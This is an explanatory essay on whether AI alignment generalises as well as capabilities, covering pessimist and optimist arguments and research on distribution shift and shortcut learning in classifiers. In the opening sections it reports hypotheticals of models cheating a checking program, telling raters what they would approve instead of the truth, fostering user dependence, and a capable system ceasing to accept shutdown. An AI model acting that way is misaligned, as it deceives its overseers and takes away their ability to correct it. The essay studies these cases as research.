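Lucius Bushnaq begins *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026) by arguing that training tolerates mistakes better when the aim is competence than when it is alignment. If engineers mean to train a model on weather records and accidentally use Spanish Wikipedia, the model will be bad at reciting weather data but will still know more than it did before. Even a model that learns to cheat a checking program may become cleverer by doing so. But if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, the model learns to be agreeable, and the mistake doesn't make it more sincere.

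Optimists reply that general competence includes most of what alignment needs. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge observes that models' training data contains human values and ethical judgements. If a model has learned them, alignment training only needs to direct it towards something it already represents, which might take little data. For example, training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while tuning it to summarise text cost thousands.

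Soares expects models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and does not think this is much evidence either way. Knowing what people value is a skill, and a model could have it without acting on it, just as a robot could have the red door marked on its map and still drive past it. The ease of tuning is better evidence for the optimists, because it concerns what a model does as well as what it knows. But it shows only that a little data can change behaviour in situations like those in the data. Several rules may fit a few thousand examples, just as many values of w fitted the corridor, and easy tuning does not show which rule the model has learned.

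### What corrects a mistake

Bushnaq's second argument is that smart systems tend to repair their own skills but not their values. For example, a model might pick up a false rule from its training data, that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. If it later designed a bridge, the wrong logarithm would make a simulation of the bridge fail. The model would look for the error, find it and learn to ignore the rule. Another model might learn to be nice but also to make people dependent on it, because raters sometimes rewarded that. It might notice this tendency, but the tendency wouldn't make a simulation fail. Whether the model tried to change would depend on its existing values, including the faulty one.

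One reply is that people can supply the missing correction. Developers train models on human preferences, so a response that raters dislike becomes less likely, just as a failed calculation does. Developers also work hard to collect examples of safe behaviour, and better models can help them produce more. Some optimists add that the raters' scores need not capture human values perfectly, because training does not necessarily make a model pursue high scores. If a penalty for a lie weakens whatever produced the lie, imperfect scores could still produce an honest model.

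How well this reply works depends on the raters. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the labels fit two policies, "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would conclude". The two policies give different answers when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one capable agent over another may produce either policy. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all shifts will report what the engineer would conclude, because that earned the most reward. Greater capability then makes the unwanted policy more certain.

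Skills can also be corrected for longer than goals. Preference training stops correcting a model when people stop scoring it, but badly designed bridges still fail after deployment. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that work for long periods without supervision. It is weaker for systems that people check every day and for skills whose results are slow or hidden, such as forecasting the next 30 years, where bad forecasts get no more correction from the world than bad values do.

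### Are values harder to learn than facts?

Another argument for pessimism is that competence may be simpler to specify than alignment. Fairly simple laws govern much of the world, and fairly simple principles of reasoning work in most parts of it. Nobody knows of an equally simple rule for "do what this person means". A learning method that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a competent system well before it produces an aligned one.

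Millidge argues that people usually know what they want before they know how to get it, and that uncertainty about what they want is easier to handle than uncertainty about how the world works. A system that doesn't know whether people would approve of an action can assume they wouldn't, and will generally do fine. But it has to explore to learn how the world works, and it has to guard against its own ignorance in the right way.

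The delivery robot could apply this kind of caution. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that parcels belong at the red door and a 40 per cent chance that they belong at the end of the corridor. A correct delivery earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2. Delivering to the red door then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2 points on average, and delivering to the end of the corridor scores −0.8. Taking the parcel back to the lift scores 0, so the robot should do that and wait for instructions.

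But this works only if the robot is uncertain. Training on an ambiguous task can just as well produce a policy that heads for the end of the corridor without representing any alternative. Someone has to build or train caution into the system, and the training examples for caution can be ambiguous too. The complexity argument is also weaker if a model must learn about human values anyway to predict what people write, because acting on those values might then add little complexity.

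### Does greater skill undo alignment training?

Soares also argues that growing competence will break earlier alignment training. He imagines a company that trains a system in many games and simulations. The system learns to pursue objectives described in English, to let its operators remove it from a game, and to avoid wishful thinking about danger. The training works until the system's abilities start to reach far beyond it. Soares predicts that the training against wishful thinking will hold, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. But he expects the system to stop accepting shutdown, because a system that has been shut down achieves almost none of its goals.

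More capable systems also tend to meet more unfamiliar situations. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes an essay by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that calls generalization "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment". Pachocki argues that smarter machines work with higher-level concepts and in environments increasingly unlike those they were trained in. If so, when a system shows impressive new skills, it is likely that nobody has tested its values under the same conditions.

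Critics dispute several steps here. The argument about shutdown assumes that a system persistently pursues some goal across situations, which a capable system might not do. A program can be very good at designing computer chips without having any plans about its own future. Abilities may also improve gradually, in which case developers could test each alignment method on slightly weaker systems before relying on it for stronger ones. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that even AIs with alien motivations can follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. On that view, a wrong goal is tolerable if it never affects behavior in situations where it could do serious harm. The delivery robot would be safe enough if its owners could be sure they would only ever use it in buildings with the red door at the end.

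### The analogy with evolution

Soares's central example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes with higher inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those that passed on more of their genes. Their descendants became able to fly to the moon, although selection had never rewarded rocket engineering. But humans did not come to care about genetic fitness, even once they could understand it. They care about things that used to correlate with it, such as good food and sex, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving. Bushnaq adds that people try to repair their outdated skills. For example, a surge of adrenaline helps someone escape from a tiger but hinders them in a maths test, so people learn to stay calm in tests, but few try to get rid of their desire for sex that produces no children.

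Pope replies in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that evolution had much less control than engineers have. It could change only the genome, which influences how a brain learns, while engineers adjust the whole trained system directly. Other critics say that genetic fitness is the wrong target for the comparison. Evolution could shape people only through drives such as hunger and the desire for status or children, and people still have those drives. These critics think behaviour drifted away from fitness because the environment changed, not because people became more intelligent.

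That last reply supports much of the argument it answers, because a changed environment is a distribution shift, and human skills survived it while the link between sex and reproduction weakened. Human skill also produced some of the changes, since people invented contraception. But evolution is a single case. It shows that goals and skills can separate, but not how often they would in systems that people train on purpose. Soares accepts that engineers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem and adjust their methods.

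### What each side should expect to see

The arguments have different implications for experiments, at least when stated plainly.

| Test | If skills generalize further | If values generalize at least as far |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same alignment training to a weaker and a stronger model, then test both in unfamiliar situations | The stronger model is more competent, but its conduct is no better, or is worse | The stronger model is more competent and behaves better |
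| Let a model work for a long time without human feedback | It corrects factual errors and keeps its unwanted habits | It corrects both, or its habits at least do not get worse |
| Give a model questions that its raters could not check | Its answers follow what raters would have approved | Its answers stay honest |
| Put a model in a situation where people's wishes are unclear | It carries on with whatever goal it learned | It holds back or asks |

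Soares expects models to do better on various measures of alignment until their abilities start to reach far beyond training, so good results on the first test before that point would fit both views. Evan Hubinger, for example, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* but remained very worried about future ones.

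Soares acknowledges that this makes his view inconvenient to test, and that people who doubt it now may go on doubting it until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could a system that passes certain thresholds of ability without the sudden break he predicts, although he cannot specify those thresholds in advance. Bushnaq's claim about self-correction is easier to test. Researchers could take a model with a known factual error and a known unwanted habit, give it a long task in which both cause trouble, and count how often it fixes each one.

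## Correlated accuracy across datasets in supervised learning

One reason to expect different kinds of performance to survive a shift together comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. The result is often a classifier, which sorts photographs or texts into categories. Classifiers receive no reward and take no actions, but they are easy to test on new data, so researchers have measured how distribution shift affects thousands of them.

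### A straight line through thousands of models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on new examples from the source each had trained on and on examples from a different source. The models ranged from large neural networks to nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training pictures. For each pair of datasets, the researchers plotted each model's accuracy on one against its accuracy on the other. For many pairs, the points fell almost exactly on a rising line.

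The line is straight only when accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. The probit function is the inverse of Φ(z), the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. It turns an accuracy of 50 per cent into 0, 84.1 per cent into 1, 97.7 per cent into 2 and 99.9 per cent into 3, so going from 97.7 to 99.9 per cent is as big an improvement as going from 50 to 84.1 per cent.

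R² is the share of the variation in the second accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and tested on a remake of that dataset. It was 0.984 for satellite images taken several years after the training images. For wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, it was 0.881 among models first trained on a large general collection of photographs, but only 0.536 among models without that pretraining.

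Most changes to training moved a model along the line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, this was true of longer training, different settings and training sets from 1 to 80 per cent of full size. The line usually lay below the diagonal, so the models lost accuracy after the shift, but by a predictable amount.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Suppose each example is a list of d measurements, and a classifier adds them up with different weights. The shift multiplies the useful signal by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the categories' averages by a distance β in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

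|probit(new accuracy) − (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

where σ is the original amount of noise. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model on the line with 97.7 per cent accuracy falls to 91.9 per cent, and one with 84.1 per cent falls to 75.8. If β = 0.5, σ = 1 and there are 100,000 measurements, a model has at least a 95 per cent chance of landing within 0.005 of the line on the probit scale. With only ten measurements, the same guarantee allows a deviation of 0.43.

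The proof works because a random direction in 100,000 dimensions almost certainly has little to do with what a particular classifier relies on. The line could disappear if an adversary who knew the classifiers chose the direction. A spurious feature can have a similar effect without an adversary if many classifiers rely on it and the shift changes it.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. In Camelyon17, a classifier decides whether a small image of tissue contains a tumour, and the test images come from a hospital outside the training data that prepares its slides differently. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, or chance, to 95 per cent at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.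 When the researchers added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, R² was 0.44 for noise that was equally strong in every direction and 0.93 for noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

### A worked example with cows and camels

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Adding invented numbers to this example shows how one shift can produce both a rising and a falling line.

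Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equal numbers of each. A classifier receives two measurements of each photograph, one of the animal's shape and one of the background. In training,

shape = y + noise
background = y + noise

where the two noises are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Either measurement alone gives the right answer 84.1 per cent of the time. After the shift, the cows stand on sand and the camels on grass, so the background measurement becomes −y + noise. Shape is the core feature and background the spurious one.

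Each classifier adds the shape measurement, w times the background measurement and a random error of its own, with standard deviation τ. It answers "cow" if the total is positive. A poorly trained classifier would have a large τ. The accuracies are

before the shift: Φ[(1 + w) / √(1 + w² + τ²)]
after the shift: Φ[(1 − w) / √(1 + w² + τ²)]

| Weight on background (w) | Classifier's own error (τ) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
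|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 74.4% | 58.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 88.7% | 76.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 92.1% | 50.0% |

The first three classifiers rely on the background equally and differ only in their own error. On the probit scale, each one's accuracy after the shift is a third of its accuracy before, so they lie on a rising line with slope 1/3. The classifiers with no error of their own differ only in how much they rely on the background. As w goes from 0 to 1, accuracy rises from 84.1 to 92.1 per cent before the shift and falls from 84.1 to 50 per cent after it.

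The highest possible accuracy on the training distribution is 92.1 per cent, so a learning program that maximises training accuracy will tend towards w = 1. Two classifiers in the table score 84.1 per cent before the shift. The one that ignores the background still scores 84.1 per cent afterwards, while the other drops to 63.1 per cent.

In a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo showed that the strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears when a shift reverses the spurious relationship between features and labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line*, by Sanyal and colleagues, reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make the correlation negative.

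### Falling lines in real data

For some time it was unclear whether models with higher in-distribution accuracy could have lower out-of-distribution accuracy on real datasets. Several large studies had found that the two accuracies rose together or showed no trend, but almost never that one fell as the other rose. Teney, Lin and colleagues argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) that earlier studies had missed these inverse correlations because of the models they chose.

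They went back to Camelyon17 with ten networks already trained on the task and retrained only the last layer of each. Using ten random starting points and one to ten passes through the data, they produced 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the training hospitals and lowered it at the new hospital. The researchers then trained 24,000 more classifiers with a method that penalises them for relying on the same features as each other. These covered a wider range of accuracies and showed more clearly that accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy on the training hospitals rose, often after the two had initially risen together.

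When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one chart, the falling lines disappeared. The points formed a vertical strip, with similar accuracy on the training hospitals and widely varying accuracy at the new one. A study that trains every model for the same length of time, or discards models with less than the best training accuracy, would produce only this strip. Comparing many network designs does not necessarily solve this problem, because different designs often learn to rely on similar features.

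They found inverse correlations on four of the five other datasets they tried. One was Waterbirds, a set of artificial images in which the link between bird type and background type reverses between training and test, as in the cow example. Another involved sorting summaries of research papers into 172 subjects, with training and test papers from different periods.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to say how often this happens in practice. The ordinary Camelyon17 classifiers covered only a narrow range of training accuracy, and the clearest pattern came from a method designed to produce unusual classifiers. Teney and colleagues suggest that as the shift grows, the pattern changes from a rising line to a vertical strip or no trend, then to a falling line, until every model does badly. They call this ordering informal. It fits the theory only loosely, since a large change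 in lighting might leave a classifier's features intact while a small change in the background reverses one of them.

### What an average can hide

If most test datasets contain no harmful reversal, a rising line reflects the datasets more than the models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument about standard robustness tests in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They call a test misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in its training data can still do well after the shift. They derived the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed accuracy on the line.

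Stanford HAI illustrates the danger with a classifier that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the training images of collapsed lungs included a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A classifier that looks for the tube would do well on any test set with many treated patients, but it would miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

If a correlation holds across most real data, a company that cares only about average accuracy on similar data can reasonably use the rising line as a forecast. But models with higher average accuracy can be less accurate for a particular group. Suppose that in the cow example only 5 per cent of the new photographs have swapped backgrounds and the rest resemble the training set. For the four classifiers without errors of their own, overall accuracy rises with reliance on the background, from 84.1 per cent to 88.1,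 89.8 and 90.0, while accuracy on the swapped photographs falls from 84.1 per cent to 76.7, 67.3 and 50.0.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in existing test sets. Their program, OODSelect, starts with a record of which models classified which examples correctly. It then searches for a subset of a given size on which models with higher training accuracy do worse. (Here "training accuracy" means accuracy on fresh examples from the training sources.)

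The largest effect involved 1,800 models that sorted chest X-rays into those with and without signs of disease. On all 71,433 test images, which came from a source absent from training, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of these images (77 per cent), it was −0.60. Both correlations can hold if accuracy changes much faster on the remaining images. For each point of accuracy that a better model loses on the 77 per cent, it must gain more than 3.3 points on the other 23 per cent to be more accurate overall.

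| Test data | Number of examples | Largest subset found with a clearly negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumour images, one of two new hospitals | 146,722 | 41% |
| Tumour images, the other hospital | 129,838 | 27% |
| Photographs of five kinds of object | 2,656 | 30% |
| Wildlife at a new location | 6,122 | 25% |
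| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 6% |

"Clearly negative" here means about −0.3 or lower. In a smaller subset of 1,000 wildlife photographs, the correlation was −0.77, compared with 0.89 for the full set. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the photographs left out tended to show the animal in the middle of the frame in daylight.

A program that searches a huge number of subsets for a negative correlation might find one by luck, so the researchers chose each subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The result also held, though more weakly, when the two groups used entirely different network designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the program was not just collecting difficult images. Because these checks used new models but the same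 images, they show that the pattern is not a quirk of particular models, but they don't show that anyone could identify the troublesome images in a new hospital's files beforehand.

Models that handle both images and text, with no specific training for these tasks, mostly behaved differently. Their correlations on the selected subsets were positive, and the weakest was 0.62. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness. The models may have seen both sets of images in training, or neither, and in either case the comparison would not involve the same shift.

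### Forecasting accuracy without the right answers

After deployment, developers often want to know how well a model performs on new data that has no labels. Several methods try to estimate this from the model's behaviour, such as its confidence or how often it agrees with other models. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. Most did well when the shift was an artificial corruption such as added noise, but they generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions, which made the methods look more reliable than they are.

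The cow example shows how a reversed feature can make a method that predicts accuracy from confidence fail. Suppose the classifier with w = 1 and no error of its own has confidence that is exactly right on the training distribution, where it averages 92.1 per cent. After the backgrounds swap, its average confidence falls to about 83 per cent, because shape and background now often point in opposite directions. The method would therefore predict about 83 per cent accuracy, but the classifier is right only half the time. Agreement between classifiers would also be misleading if they all relied on the background, since they would often make the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues include Waterbirds and two similar datasets in their benchmark, and test each on the group of images where models do worst.

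### Why accuracy cannot stand in for a goal

When classifiers' accuracy on one dataset is plotted against their accuracy on another, both axes measure how often they give the answer their designers wanted. That depends on both what a classifier can detect and which rule it applies, so a rising line doesn't show that skills and intended goals survive distribution shift together.

A second score can sometimes distinguish a classifier that has lost its skill from one that is applying it to the wrong feature. A classifier that looks only at the background names the right animal in 15.9 per cent of the swapped photographs, which looks like a loss of skill. But it identifies the background correctly in 84.1 per cent of them, the same rate as before the swap, so it has kept its skill and is classifying the background instead of the animal. A classifier that guesses at random scores 50 per cent on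 both counts, but so does the classifier with w = 1, which gives equal weight to shape and background. To tell these two apart, the tester also needs photographs with the usual backgrounds, on which the w = 1 classifier scores 92.1 per cent.

Correlations across many models are even less informative about the rule any one of them has learned. If every classifier in a study gives the background a weight of 0.5 and the classifiers differ only in their own error, their accuracies before and after the shift will be perfectly correlated on the probit scale, even though they all rely on a spurious feature. Correlations among alignment tests of language models call for the same caution, because they may also reflect something the models share.

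The slope of the line does not settle the matter either. In that study, it would be one third. It would also be one third if none of the classifiers used the background and the new photographs were so blurred that the shape signal fell to a third of its former strength. The classifiers in the first study lose accuracy because they all use a rule that the new photographs contradict, while those in the second lose accuracy because the blur obscures the animals. An engineer could tell these causes apart by testing the classifiers on sharp photographs of cows on sand, but not by adding more classifiers to either plot.

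## Shortcut learning in supervised models

A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and works until that feature stops accompanying the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected many such cases under this name. In a simple demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of appearance.

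In a similar medical case, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 80 per cent of them show pneumonia, and half from one where 10 per cent do. A network could be right 85 per cent of the time, using no information from the lungs, by labelling every scan from the first hospital "pneumonia" and every scan from the second "healthy".

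Geirhos and colleagues describe such errors as a failure to generalise "in the intended direction", rather than a failure to learn or to generalise at all. The X-ray network, for example, was very good at telling hospitals apart. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks learn whatever is easiest, but left open what makes one feature easier than another. Researchers have since partly answered that question through experiments, and have also found that networks that use a shortcut have often learned the intended feature too.

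### What makes a feature easy to learn

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer in training) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data with a core feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut feature that was right less often but had a stronger signal. Signal strength would not affect an ideal classifier, because it could rescale the features.

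When the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong, real networks relied on it more than the ideal classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. Linear networks showed little bias, but one layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

The researchers also derived a rule for a simplified two-layer network. Let a be a feature's signal strength and μ the distance from each category's average to the midpoint between the two averages, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of a × μ. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has μ = 1.04. The network therefore becomes more sensitive to the less reliable feature once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact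 figure means little for real networks, but the rule shows how a strong signal can make up for lower reliability.

In photographs, the background often has a stronger signal than the object because it covers more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The networks did better on birds in unusual surroundings when the researchers made the birds larger, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour. Agents trained in mazes also have feature preferences, which affect where they go.

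### How one feature can stop a network learning another

A useful feature can also prevent a network from learning other useful features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, worked out a fuller theory. A two-way classifier usually trains to reduce the quantity

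log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is positive if the classifier gets the example right and grows with its confidence. The strength with which an example pushes the network to change is

1 / (1 + e^m)

This value is 0.5 at m = 0, when the network gives both classes equal probability, and about 0.007 at m = 5. So if a network reaches m = 5 on an example by using colour alone, that example pushes it to learn about shape only about one seventy-fifth as strongly as it did at m = 0.

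Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every move right, so nothing pushes it to learn chess. In their view, the problem is that the network learned only the arrows.

Their remedy is a penalty on large output scores, which stops any one feature from raising m very far. They tested it by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The digits' colour matched the label 80 to 90 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent in the test. An ordinary network scored 91.1 per cent in training and 23.7 per cent in the test. With the penalty, the scores were 70.0 and 68.4 per cent. The second network had still learned the colours, since both networks scored 9.4 per cent when given only colour. But it had also learned the shapes,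 and it usually classified by shape when it saw both. The researchers used test data to choose the strength of the penalty, which engineers could do only if they already knew what shift to expect.

The formula also suggests that a shortcut has to be almost perfect to completely prevent the network from learning other features. If the shortcut fails on 5 per cent of the training examples, m stays low on those examples and they continue to train the network to use other features.

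### Equally accurate networks that differ after a shift

Chance also affects what a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The copies that did slightly better on ordinary photographs were not reliably better on pixelated ones.

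Ten copies of a network were tested on detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between copies on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe are cancerous, so a network needs to use the marks to get the highest possible score on such photographs. Every copy of the network trained on them should then have the same fault. The delivery robot is a case of underspecification, because both policies earned full points in training.

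Retraining a model with different random seeds is an easy way to look for underspecification, but agreement between the copies is only weak evidence against it. If one feature is much more available than another, every copy may learn the same shortcut even though a better rule also fits the training data.

### Recognising the bird but answering by the background

Most of the layers in an image classifier turn a photograph into a list of features. The last layer scores each category with a weighted sum of those features. A network that relies on a shortcut may never have extracted the core feature, or it may have extracted it but given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, designed experiments to distinguish these possibilities.

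Their main example was also Waterbirds. In the standard training set, only 240 of the 4,795 pictures show a land bird over water or a water bird over land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classifies worst.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of the data and tested each network on birds against a background of land or water and on the same birds against plain grey.

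| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, land or water background | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Against a grey background, all four networks recognised the birds about equally well. With land or water behind the birds, scores for the networks in the first three rows ranged from 38 to 92 per cent. Testing only how well the networks could recognise birds would have given almost no evidence about which ones would rely on the background instead.

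The bottom row is a reason for caution about the middle column, because it suggests that unfamiliar scenery can confuse a network that has no shortcut. The network trained only on grey pictures cannot have learned a link between birds and backgrounds, yet it did about as well with land or water behind the birds as the network trained on 95 per cent matching pictures.

The second experiment tested the explanation more directly. The researchers replaced only the last layer of a trained network, fitting the new one on a small, separate set of examples in which every combination of label and spurious feature was equally common. The background gives no information about the bird in such a set, so giving it weight would not help the new layer predict the label. In the cow example, this would reduce the weight on the background, w, to 0. The new layer can only add up existing features, so if it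 succeeds, the earlier layers must already have extracted the core feature.

They did this on four datasets. Besides recognising birds, the networks had to detect blond hair, contradictions between sentences, and toxic comments. In the training data, blond hair was correlated with being a woman, contradictions with words such as "no" and "never", and toxic comments with mentions of particular groups of people.

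| Task | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Contradiction between sentences | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rose on every task and was either higher than that of a leading method that trains the whole network using group labels, or within about three points of it. Average accuracy fell because the shortcuts help on data like the training set.

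The bird networks had previously trained on a large general collection of photographs and might have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder, such as a car or a truck. When the halves always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0 per cent on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the bottom half well if it showed other digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks. When 1 or 5 per cent of the training images had mismatched halves, the networks learned even the cars and trucks almost as well as networks that never saw the top digit. This is what one would expect from the arithmetic of gradient starvation.

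Retraining only the last layer does not always stop a network from relying on a shortcut. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, a standard network classified them by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Fitting a new last layer to pictures without their usual textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4 per cent. Much of the preference for texture must therefore come from the earlier layers.

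### How far the parallel with goals goes

Retraining the last layer takes only minutes, even for large image networks. Shah and colleagues consider a model capable of a task if it can be quickly tuned to do it. By that test, the Waterbirds networks were capable of sorting birds by type even while their answers partly followed the background. This is the closest parallel in supervised learning to a system that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

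The delivery robot uses its steering skill to take the parcel to the blank wall, but the classifier does not use its ability to recognise birds when it labels an image by its background. A classifier also produces a single label, rather than working towards an outcome over many steps and looking for another route when something blocks its path. Ngo and colleagues' worry that better prediction would make a misdirected robot more effective has no clear equivalent for classifiers.

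Classifiers can also rely on a shortcut to varying degrees, because they can mix the two rules in a way that a robot choosing where to put down a parcel cannot. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If a water bird on land gets +3 from the bird and −2 from the background, the total is still positive and the network classifies the bird correctly.

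The remedy may not carry over to agents either. It works because the network already has the useful features and one known layer sets their weights. These experiments give no reason to think an agent's goal is stored in its last layer, or in any part that engineers could replace without damaging its skills. Engineers also can't assemble the balanced examples without knowing which feature is spurious. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method, by Qiu and colleagues, that removes this requirement by giving more weight to held-out examples the network handles badly, but someone still has to supply the right answers.

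### When everything degrades together

In all these cases the network kept responding strongly to something in its input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that, across eight image and text datasets, networks' outputs instead drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. If 70 per cent of the X-rays in a training set were healthy, for example, that answer would be "70 per cent likely to be healthy" for every scan.

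The researchers traced this to the size of the signals inside the network. Each layer responds most strongly to patterns common in training. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then depends mostly on the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. In trained networks, these add up to roughly the best single answer to give without seeing the input.

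Engineers can use this by choosing a training task whose best constant answer is cautious. In one experiment, a network could name one of ten categories or abstain, scoring 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same category would earn an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant answer was to abstain. A network trained to predict the points for each option abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, for which abstaining had never been a right answer in training, kept naming categories.

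Here the core and spurious features fade together, and a network that has lost one does not keep confidently using the other. But Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they blurred the faces in photographs, a network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant answer. When they added speckled noise, the network's internal signals grew stronger and it predicted higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

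If they are right, the kind of shift matters as much as its size. A shift that weakens every feature weakens the whole output, as thick fog in the corridor might do to the delivery robot's. A shift that leaves the spurious feature intact, or strengthens it, can produce confident mistakes. Moving the red door is a shift of this kind, because the end of the corridor stays as easy to see as before. Kang and colleagues studied single predictions and left for future work the question of whether systems that act over many steps behave the same way.

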